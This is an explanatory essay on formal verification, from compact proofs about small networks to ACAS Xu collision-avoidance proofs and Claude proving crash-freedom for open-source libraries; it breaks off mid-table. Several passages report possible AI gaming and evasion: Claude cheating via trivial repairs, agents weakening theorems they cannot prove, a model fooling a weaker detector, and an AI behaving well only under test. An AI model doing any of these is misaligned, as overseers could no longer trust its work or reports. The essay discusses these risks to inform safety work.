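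Gross still sees a use for compact proofs in grading explanations, especially those produced by AI. When OpenAI had one language model label the neurons of another, it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. If the model had to write a proof, people could judge its explanation by how short the proof was and how tight the bound was. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise treats compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, whatever its source.

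AI has made proofs much easier to find, but it can rescue the original aim only if there are compact proofs to find, meaning proofs that are quick to check. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the small errors in a network don't build up.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 project, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the main obstacle is having to prove that something has no structure. Someone estimating what share of the digits of π are 0 can treat the digits as random and guess a tenth. Similarly, in a heuristic explanation of a network, you assume that its parts are unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and you revise the estimate if someone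 finds another. For the largest-number networks, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. However, a connection nobody has noticed can make the estimate badly wrong.

ARC scores these explanations by "surprise accounting", which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once you have the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of one coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

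- With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, so the total is 256 bits.
- The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each output then carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, so the total is 1 + 106.25, or about 107 bits.
- The two halves of the circuit are exact opposites, so the output is always "A or not A". This costs 1 bit for the last gate and 1 for each of 22 pairs of parts that have to match. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

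The third explanation is a proof, but a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be one. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs thoroughly, the best explanation might be that the outputs look random.

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see it once. Someone who knows how the conditions combine needs only about three million runs to estimate the three probabilities, and can then multiply them. Multiplying them relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability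 would be a trillion times higher.

For some networks, no runs are needed. Suppose the mouse's readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1. The average outputs of its four units are then 0.25, 0.0625, 0.25 and 0.0625, so the average y is 0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0. Averaging y over 100 random readings would typically give an answer off by about 0.04. The algorithm in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* does something similar for larger ReLU networks by carrying an approximate probability distribution through the layers. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities about 100 times too small for sampling to detect.

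ARC has since announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on these algorithms. But the weights in these networks were random, and training creates structure that the present method doesn't track. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks. One of the larger ones has 432 parameters, and ARC would consider matching sampling on it a major breakthrough.

### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

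ARC's programme depends on explanations existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map every string of 3n bits to a different string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

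The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some short hint for every circuit with this coincidence, but accepts no hint for 99 per cent of random circuits. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement about short proofs that most complexity theorists think is false. Because the program may accept hints for the other 1 per cent, a hint can be good evidence without being a proof.

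ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but says it might change direction if the conjecture were refuted. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) states a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true. Even if it is true and a hint exists, the hint may be very hard to find. ARC hopes to build the explanation of a network while training it, using about as much computation as the training does.

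### What the mechanism adds

A brute-force proof would give the same result for a network that stored the answers to all 16.8 million lists in a table as for one that attends to the largest number and copies it. The shorter proofs, however, depend on how the network gets its answer. This matters to anyone who wants to know what a system is trying to do, because two systems can agree on every input anyone has tried and still work differently. Whether any such mechanism amounts to a goal is a separate question. ARC's explanations may not help people see the difference, since ARC expects them to be as large as the network and possibly as hard to understand.

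Gross hopes that a compact proof could also reveal more than its theorem states. The theorem might be that, for every prompt up to a certain length, a second model would classify the first model's answer as safe. The second model could be wrong, but a short enough proof would show what makes the answers look safe, and people could then consider whether it also makes them safe. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

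In both schemes the mathematics is about what a second program returns, and someone still has to connect that output to actual harm. Even for the mouse, whose network we understand completely, the explanation would be the same if someone replaced the smell sensor with a light sensor.

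## When does a proof about a program say anything about the physical world?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The alarm was false because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth.

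Twenty-five years later, in *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) wrote that he thought a proof that the station's programs were correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Before engineers write a program, they decide which features of the world matter and ignore the rest. A model for giving drugs, for example, might include the patient's weight but not their taste in music. The engineers then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A "proof of correctness" shows that whatever obeys the program also satisfies the specification. This means that two descriptions agree, which Smith wanted to call "relative consistency". Logicians had a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but nobody had one of how models relate to the world. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so their specification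 would probably have omitted it too.

A specification can also fail to capture what people want even when the task is purely mathematical. Smith imagined a program that must split a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14 and gets back 1 and 14. They add that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith thought that attempts at proof were useful because they often reveal such mistakes. But they don't test whether the model matches the world, and neither does a simulation, because its designers build it from the same model. Only use in the real setting tests the model, and Smith pointed out that a missile defence system would never be tested realistically.

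### Fetzer and the replies

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) traces proofs about programs to a small program that Alan Turing proved correct in 1948. Some of the field's founders made large claims for such proofs. In 1969, Tony Hoare wrote that people could, in principle, use deduction alone to work out from a program's text every consequence of executing it.

The philosopher James Fetzer attacked that idea in 1988 in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A theorem about an abstract object, such as the formula for y, can be certain. But a running program is a physical process, and people can learn what it does only from experience. No theorem can guarantee that a particular chip will turn a reading of 0.8 into 0.5, since that depends on its transistors.

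In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, that the field's technical papers carefully described the limits of proof, and that Fetzer had ignored successful work on compilers, operating systems and processors. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made that promise, and that a compiler or processor in use is a physical thing, however good the proof about its design.

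The computer scientist Peter Ladkin offers a shorter refutation in *Fetzer* (2019). Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that the program meets it, even on real hardware, so verification is possible. This argument succeeds against the unqualified claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a specification that no machine could violate. Fetzer's objection applies again once a specification excludes anything a chip might physically do.

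By the end, the two sides disagreed more about what the field had promised than about what a proof could guarantee about a chip. Fetzer insisted in a later exchange that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, and his ten critics had never claimed certainty about transistors. Engineers also rely on measured properties of steel when they calculate the load a bridge can carry, and few people think this makes the calculation worthless. A proof's practical value depends on which assumptions it needs and how well people have tested them.

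### Assumptions, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave engineers a way to keep track of this in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They separate the requirement, R, from the specification, S, which here describes what the machine does where it meets the world. W contains the bridging assumptions, which are supposed to hold whatever the machine does. The engineers' job is to show that

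W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. For the mouse:

- W: when the cheese is on the right, the sensor reads between 0.2 and 1.
- S: when the sensor reads between 0.2 and 1, the mouse turns right.
- R: when the cheese is on the right, the mouse turns towards it.

If the cheese is on the right, then by W the reading is between 0.2 and 1, so by S the mouse turns right, towards the cheese. The earlier proof about y establishes most of S, but the rest depends on the chip and the wiring.

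Now suppose the cheese is still on the right, but a draught has carried the smell across the room and the sensor reads −0.3. Then y is −0.3 and the mouse turns left, away from the cheese, so R has failed. S is still true, because it covers only readings from 0.2 to 1, but W is false. If the draught is weaker and the sensor reads 0.1, W is also false, but the mouse happens to turn towards the cheese. When W is false, we lose the reason to expect R, but R may still hold.

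Jackson liked to illustrate the scheme with an airliner that should allow reverse thrust only when it is moving along the runway. Its software can't observe the runway, so it checks whether the wheels are turning. Even if the software does this perfectly, it will block reverse thrust when the wheels slide over a film of water without turning, which is when the pilot needs it most.

If W can never be true, R follows from it, and so does every other statement, so Zave and Jackson require W and S to be consistent. Language models that translate mathematics into formal statements sometimes write assumptions that can't be true. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave such a model the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model formalized it with x as a whole number. No whole number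 satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became provable.

Smith had complained that designers drift towards specifying what a machine does internally, such as raising a line by three volts, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if an attack is real. Zave and Jackson accept a specification about voltages, provided that someone also writes down how the voltages relate to missiles. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks most of the danger comes from this step, and writes in a column that egdaylight quotes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

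### Below the model

W includes assumptions about the computer itself as well as facts about the room. A memory cell stores a bit as a small electric charge, and an attack called Rowhammer can change that charge without writing to the cell. A program repeatedly accesses the cells on either side of the target until the electrical disturbance changes the target's charge. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

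One changed bit would be enough to make the mouse turn the wrong way. The output weight of its first unit is 1, and float32 stores the sign of that number in a single bit. If that bit flips, the weight becomes −1. A reading of 0.8 then gives y = −0.8 − 0.3 = −1.1, and the mouse turns left. The theorem about the original formula is still true, but the chip now computes a different formula.

A program can also leak information through side channels, such as how long it takes to run. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch. Someone could prove that it accepts the right password and rejects all others. But the program takes slightly longer when more of the first letters are right, and an attacker who can measure this can find the letters one at a time. For eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses,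 while trying every password could take about 209 billion.

A password checker can leak the password through its running time even when every assumption behind its proof is true, because the specification covers only which passwords the program accepts. One remedy is to include time in the formal model and prove that the program takes the same steps whatever the secret is. That proof relies on an assumption about how long the processor takes over each step. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks on processors that start executing instructions before determining whether they are needed. The processor discards unneeded results, but the work leaves traces in its cache (a small, fast memory) that another program can detect by timing its own reads. The usual formal models of a processor describe the results of its instructions but omit these traces.

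A program that has been proved correct can fail on a real machine even without an attacker. In *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, the engineer Peter Bishop (2019) notes that a proof may assume unlimited memory for a program's unfinished tasks, while the real machine can run out, and that a right answer can come too late to be useful. Proofs are always conditional, in Bishop's words, on "factors that lie outside the abstraction used for the proof".

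### How verified software has fared

None of this shows how often verified software fails in practice. The best-known test is seL4, an operating-system core. Its 2009 proof shows that the C code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input, assuming that the compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware work. The seL4 team later extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer assumes that the compiler works. They also proved that seL4 can keep one program's information from reaching another, but that proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

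DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this kind of software on vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. At the start, a team of professional attackers easily took over a small drone. In 2015 the team attacked Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter that ran seL4 and other verified components. They started with access to part of the on-board computer system but couldn't reach the flight controls in six weeks. They weren't limited to attacks that the formal model covered, so their failure is some evidence for the assumptions as well as for the code, though it only shows what one team could do in that time.

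A third source of evidence is a search for bugs. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
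| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The proofs had done what they were for. The bugs were in the places where somebody had assumed something.

More recent cases look similar. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes how random inputs broke a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. One bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, and another was in a part that nobody had proved correct. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, May 2026) discusses a bug in a virtual machine whose makers had announced a project to verify all its core components. The verification had established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

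Even a tiny program can be proved correct and still produce output that looks wrong to a reader. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses "leftpad", a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. One verified version adds too few when the text is a letter with several accents. A computer can store such a letter as several codes, and the theorem counts each code, but a reader sees only one letter.

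### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The contributors included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on the compact proofs about small transformers.

Nobody wrote a new specification for each library. The libraries already belonged to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests them with large numbers of random inputs. For each test there is a "fuzz harness", a short program that passes the input to the library and fails if something goes wrong. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems:

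1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. Software combines that program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem. The theorem is that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check, whatever the modelled operating system does.
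3. Claude writes a proof, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it.

If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. But Claude could also use a repair to cheat, for example by making the program do nothing. The project therefore penalised repairs, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and audited every repair.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, a size random tests rarely reach. OpenNET (2026), a Russian news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read the proofs, but that doesn't matter if the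 checker works. Computing costs are still high, and reducing them is one of the next aims.

The theorems cover less than a reader might assume from the word "verified". They apply only to programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and Claude found no proof for some targets. Where Claude repaired a library, the theorem applies to the repaired version. The theorems are about RISC-V programs, although Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor types in ordinary computers and phones.

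Lim and colleagues object on a more basic level that a fuzz harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. They constructed a small library that lets a program open some data, read it in pieces and close it. The library checks each read request against the total size of the data, not against what is left. The harness reads once, so it never crashes, and a proof that it never crashes would be correct. But if the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, even though the library is meant for reading in pieces. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the proof needs an extra W that nobody had written down, which is that every program reads only once.

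One proposal is to use harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls to a library, and such harnesses have been released for 29 libraries. Theorems about them are harder to prove, because the sequences can be arbitrarily long and the library's state carries over from one call to the next. For now, proving them is left as a challenge to others.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic dealt with part of the processor problem. Malte Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents what Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a run of an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to exit. The program uses glibc, the standard library on most Linux systems, which makes even simple programs complicated. One glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, while the equivalent in the simpler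 library that Anthropic used has 14.

The proof has its own W. It assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The last assumption would rule out rowhammer. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code runs.

### What is left to check

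Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, as it runs on ARM processors. One of the properties is that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a machine can check. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to judge and trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

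Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make verification common because when a language model invents a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. No such checker exists for the 26,000 lines, so someone has to compare them with what people want and with how processors behave.

AI can help to write those lines, but so far it is less reliable at this than at proof. Tolmach and Klaus report that one AI agent's formal statements were well formed 89.5 per cent of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5 per cent of the time. In another test, researchers asked Claude to model how a particular database keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the database. An agent rewarded for completing proofs also has a reason to weaken a theorem that it can't prove.

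Using a proof checker also requires care. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that Lean's definition of one text operation disagreed with the compiled code that performs it. For a certain input, the definition gives an empty text and the compiled code gives a non-empty one. A proof that may use both results can derive that the two texts are equal, and anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The error came from trusting the compiled code to match its definition, not from the core of Lean, which checks the logical steps.

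These libraries are still a favourable case because "the program doesn't crash" is a requirement about the computer. W only has to describe a processor and an operating system, which people designed and documented. At Thule, W would have had to describe everything in the sky that reflects radar. For the mouse, W was one sentence about a sensor reading at a single moment, and it didn't describe how smell spreads through the room or where the mouse will be after it turns.

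## What is gained when the surroundings are modelled as well?

Suppose the mouse runs at 10 centimetres a second and, when it turns, completes a full circle in six seconds. That circle is about 19 centimetres across. If the cheese is well inside the circle on the mouse's right, the smell is stronger on the right, so y is positive and the mouse turns right. The cheese stays on its right as it goes round, so the mouse keeps circling and never reaches it. This happens even though the theorem about the network is true, the sensor works and every command is correct.

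No theorem about a single run of the network could reveal this failure, because it comes from how each turn changes the next reading. Whether the mouse arrives is a closed-loop property, which means it depends on how the network and its surroundings act on each other over time. To prove such a property, we need an environment model, a mathematical description of the surroundings. Here we can model the mouse as a point with a heading and the cheese as a fixed point, with x positive exactly when the cheese is on the right and negative when it is on the left. In this model, the mouse reaches any cheese that starts more than 20 centimetres away, unless it is directly behind. Cheese that far away lies outside both turning circles, so the mouse turns until it faces the cheese and then runs straight at it. Unlike the theorems about x and y, this theorem is about a point that represents the cheese.

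*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the general scheme. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the two models running together always have that property. If they don't, it usually returns a counterexample, which is a run that ends in a violation. The environment model has the same role as W in Zave and Jackson's scheme, but it covers a whole course of events.

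### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system under development that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are the distance to another aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the system's own previous output. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

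Engineers had computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up over 2 gigabytes, which they worried was too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time to equal altitude (nine values). Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

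Katz and colleagues proved open-loop properties of these networks in 2017. For example, they proved that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the output is never "clear of conflict". This held for all 42 networks they tested it on, and the proofs took about eight hours altogether. Another property turned out to be false, which exposed an input where a network disagreed with the table. Such problems have since become routine. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tools had about two minutes for each of 186 of them, some of which had originally taken days.

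The formula for the head-on property is much narrower than its description in words. It covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. At those speeds, two aircraft at the same altitude meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move one of them sideways by only about 20 feet in that time, so the property could hold even if every such encounter ended in a crash. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call properties of this kind "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

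### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove what people actually want, which is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. This depends on how the aircraft moves when it gets an advisory, and on the advisories it gets in the following seconds. Their flight equations are

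x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u

where x and y give the aircraft's position, v is its constant speed, θ is its heading, u is the turn rate that the advisory sets, and a prime means "rate of change". The equations for the intruder are the same with u = 0. (They would also do for the mouse.)

In the model, the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Real encounters are harder, but a safe system should at least work under these conditions.

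Their method is a form of reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can get into. It runs backwards:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on them.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into small pieces. With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are about 1.27 million.
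3. For each piece, run the flight equations back by one second to find the states that could have led there. Keep only those in which the network would really have given the advisory that leads there.
4. Repeat this until no states are left, in which case the near-collision can't happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and so out of the system's range. In the second case, there is a path from an ordinary starting position to a near-collision.

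The search found such paths within a minute. Rounding might have caused them, so Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the near-collisions still happened. In one, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and had already cleared the path of an intruder flying at 1,100. It would have avoided the near-collision by flying straight on, but a series of right-turn advisories took it back into the intruder's path, and about a minute later the two were 254 feet apart.

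Another near-collision came after 159 seconds, with the intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, and the network's input for its direction went from −180 degrees to 180 degrees. These values are as far apart as the input allows, although they represent the same direction, and the output switched from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause of the near-collision.

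An earlier evaluation had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own idealised conditions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When one was climbing or descending relative to the other, only about one encounter in 21 million led to a near-collision, so most batches contained none.

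They then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved that the version with rounded inputs avoids near-collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is around the speed of sound. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again produced a near-collision.

Even this proof applies only to the rounded version, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to fly that version. It also tests the separation only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so they could pass too close between tests. Bak and Tran say that the method can be extended to continuous time. The gaps between tests don't affect the near-collisions they found, because in those cases the aircraft were too close at the moment of a test.

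### Proofs with no time limit

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved some closed-loop properties in 2019, for simpler networks that they trained themselves. For the version that advises turns, they divided all encounters into 74 million cells, found every advisory the networks could give in each cell, and worked forwards to calculate which cells could come next. Eventually the set of reachable cells stopped changing. It contained no near-collision, so within the model the system is safe for all future time.

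The model was narrow, with the aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. When both had the same speed, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety, and a position error of up to 5 per cent also defeated the proof. In the version that advises climbs and descents, a pilot delay of three seconds made near-collisions reachable. The pilot would still be following an old advisory when the output reversed, and then it would reverse again. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof. (At the same two speeds, Bak and Tran later proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.)

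Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, separated the proof about the aircraft's motion from the proof about the network. A team that included Platzer had already proved that an aircraft stays safe indefinitely if every advisory belongs to a permitted set, which depends on the situation. Teuber and colleagues then only had to verify an open-loop property, that the network's output always belongs to that set. They tested eight networks that advise climbs and descents, with an intruder in level flight, and two passed while six failed. In one failure, the output changed from "climb" to "descend" and a near-collision followed six seconds later. They left out the "clear of conflict" output, so the two successful proofs don't cover the moments when the system gives no warning.

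Another remedy is to keep part of the old table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a design in which the software checks a small stored table first and runs the network only if the situation isn't in it.

### From metres to network inputs

*Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, gives a small example in which a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. At each step, a network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the middle of the road and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. In the environment model, the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. The network has to satisfy one open-loop property: if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle, its output is within 1.25 of "previous reading minus twice the current reading".

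If you put such an output into the equations of motion, the car's old position and velocity cancel out. Its next distance from the middle depends only on four terms: twice the current sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25), the network's deviation (less than 1.25) and the change in the wind (at most 1). These add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. The next reading is within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies again. Combined with the environment model, a property of one run of the network is therefore enough to prove that a car that starts in the middle never leaves the road.

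But the network doesn't receive metres. Networks learn better from scaled numbers, so the software first converts the range from −4 to 4 metres into 0 to 1. The verifier needs the property in those terms. "Within 3.25 metres" becomes "between 0.09375 and 0.90625", and the condition on the output y becomes

2.75 < 16a − 8b + y < 5.25

where a and b are the scaled current and previous readings. Hardly anyone could look at this and see that it keeps a car on a road. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the scaled numbers with proofs about physical quantities. People usually write the property separately for the training software, the verifier and the proof checker, and judge informally that the versions agree. If someone used the wrong scale in one of them, each tool could still report success and the car could still leave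 the road.

With Vehicle, people write the property once, in metres, and the software translates it. The team has proved that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve the property's meaning, but has not formally proved this for the translation for the proof checker. Vehicle also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. In 2026 Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues connected Vehicle to four proof checkers in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. They proved that a medical device with a neural controller, modelled with differential equations, stays safe for an unlimited time.

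The conversion from metres to scaled numbers is mathematics, so people can prove it correct. The claim that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres is still a bridging assumption, and so is the limit on the wind.

### Checking the model during operation

Some bridging assumptions can be tested while the machine runs. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use the model from the proof to generate a monitor, a formula that checks whether the model allows the change in values over each step. If the model doesn't allow it, the machine can switch to a fallback, such as braking. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) carried the proof down to machine code, including the effects of rounding. The remaining assumption is that the physical surroundings match the model, and verified monitors test this during operation. The team tried it on ordinary robot hardware.

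For the car, a monitor could estimate each change in the wind from three successive readings and the network's output. Because each reading can be off by 0.25 metres, the estimate can be off by as much as 1. To avoid all false alarms, the monitor would have to accept estimates of up to 2, but the real change could then be as large as 3, enough to push the car off the road. The monitor also could not test the sensor's accuracy without another source of information about the car's position.

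Better sensors would help with that, but a monitor can only test steps that have already happened. An intruder might fly straight for a minute and then turn in the last second. The monitor would detect that the proof's assumption of straight flight had failed, but too late for any manoeuvre to help. So a monitor can't guarantee that the proof will still apply a second from now. The fallback also needs its own proof, under assumptions that still hold when the original ones fail.

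### Cameras

In all these cases the input is a few measurements, such as a distance or a speed. If an aircraft uses a camera to find its way along a runway, the input is thousands of brightness values. The environment model would have to specify which pictures the camera can produce when the aircraft is two metres left of the centre line, at dusk, in rain, with worn paint on the ground. No formula defines which images show a runway. Daggitt and colleagues give this as the reason Vehicle isn't easy to apply to computer vision.

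Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a component that tells people from other objects, and suggest that engineers specify the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is much clearer, but proving that the vehicle meets it would still require a premise about what the component outputs when someone is standing in the road.

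One way to get such a premise is to use a second network as a model of the pictures. A benchmark in the 2025 competition does this for handwritten digits. A generator network takes a picture of a digit and a list of numbers, and produces an altered picture for the classifier. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label for every list of numbers within a small distance of a central one. This is an ordinary open-loop problem. To apply the theorem to real pictures, we assume instead that the generator can produce the changes that occur in them. For a runway, the generator would have to turn the aircraft's position into a picture, and if it never drew tyre marks, the theorem wouldn't cover a runway that had them.

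Such a system also has to be verified as a closed loop, because each steering command changes the next picture. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies an aircraft that taxis by itself and reports that some of the resulting questions about the network were difficult for the leading verifiers.

ACAS Xu was a comparatively favourable case because seven inputs describe an encounter, the physics fits on one line, and aviation already has an agreed definition of a near-collision. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour city traffic. Engineers often deal with unknown surroundings by letting the model include more behaviour than is really possible, but in city traffic that would probably produce too many false alarms for the verification to be useful.

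## Could the effects of a general AI be guaranteed without knowing its goals?

ACAS Xu does one narrow job, and its networks imitate a table that engineers computed, so there is no need to investigate its goals. A general AI might pursue goals its developers don't know about, and it might behave well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to limit the harm from such a system without first finding out its goals. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro.

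The proposal has three components. An environment model predicts what would happen in the world if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the effects are acceptable in the model, or bounds the probability that they aren't. The verifier can check the AI's output instead of its weights, so a guarantee is possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

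Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. But engineers achieved that with calculations and safety margins, not proofs that a bridge can't fall.

### How strong a guarantee?

Each component comes in degrees, which the proposal numbers by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

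| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
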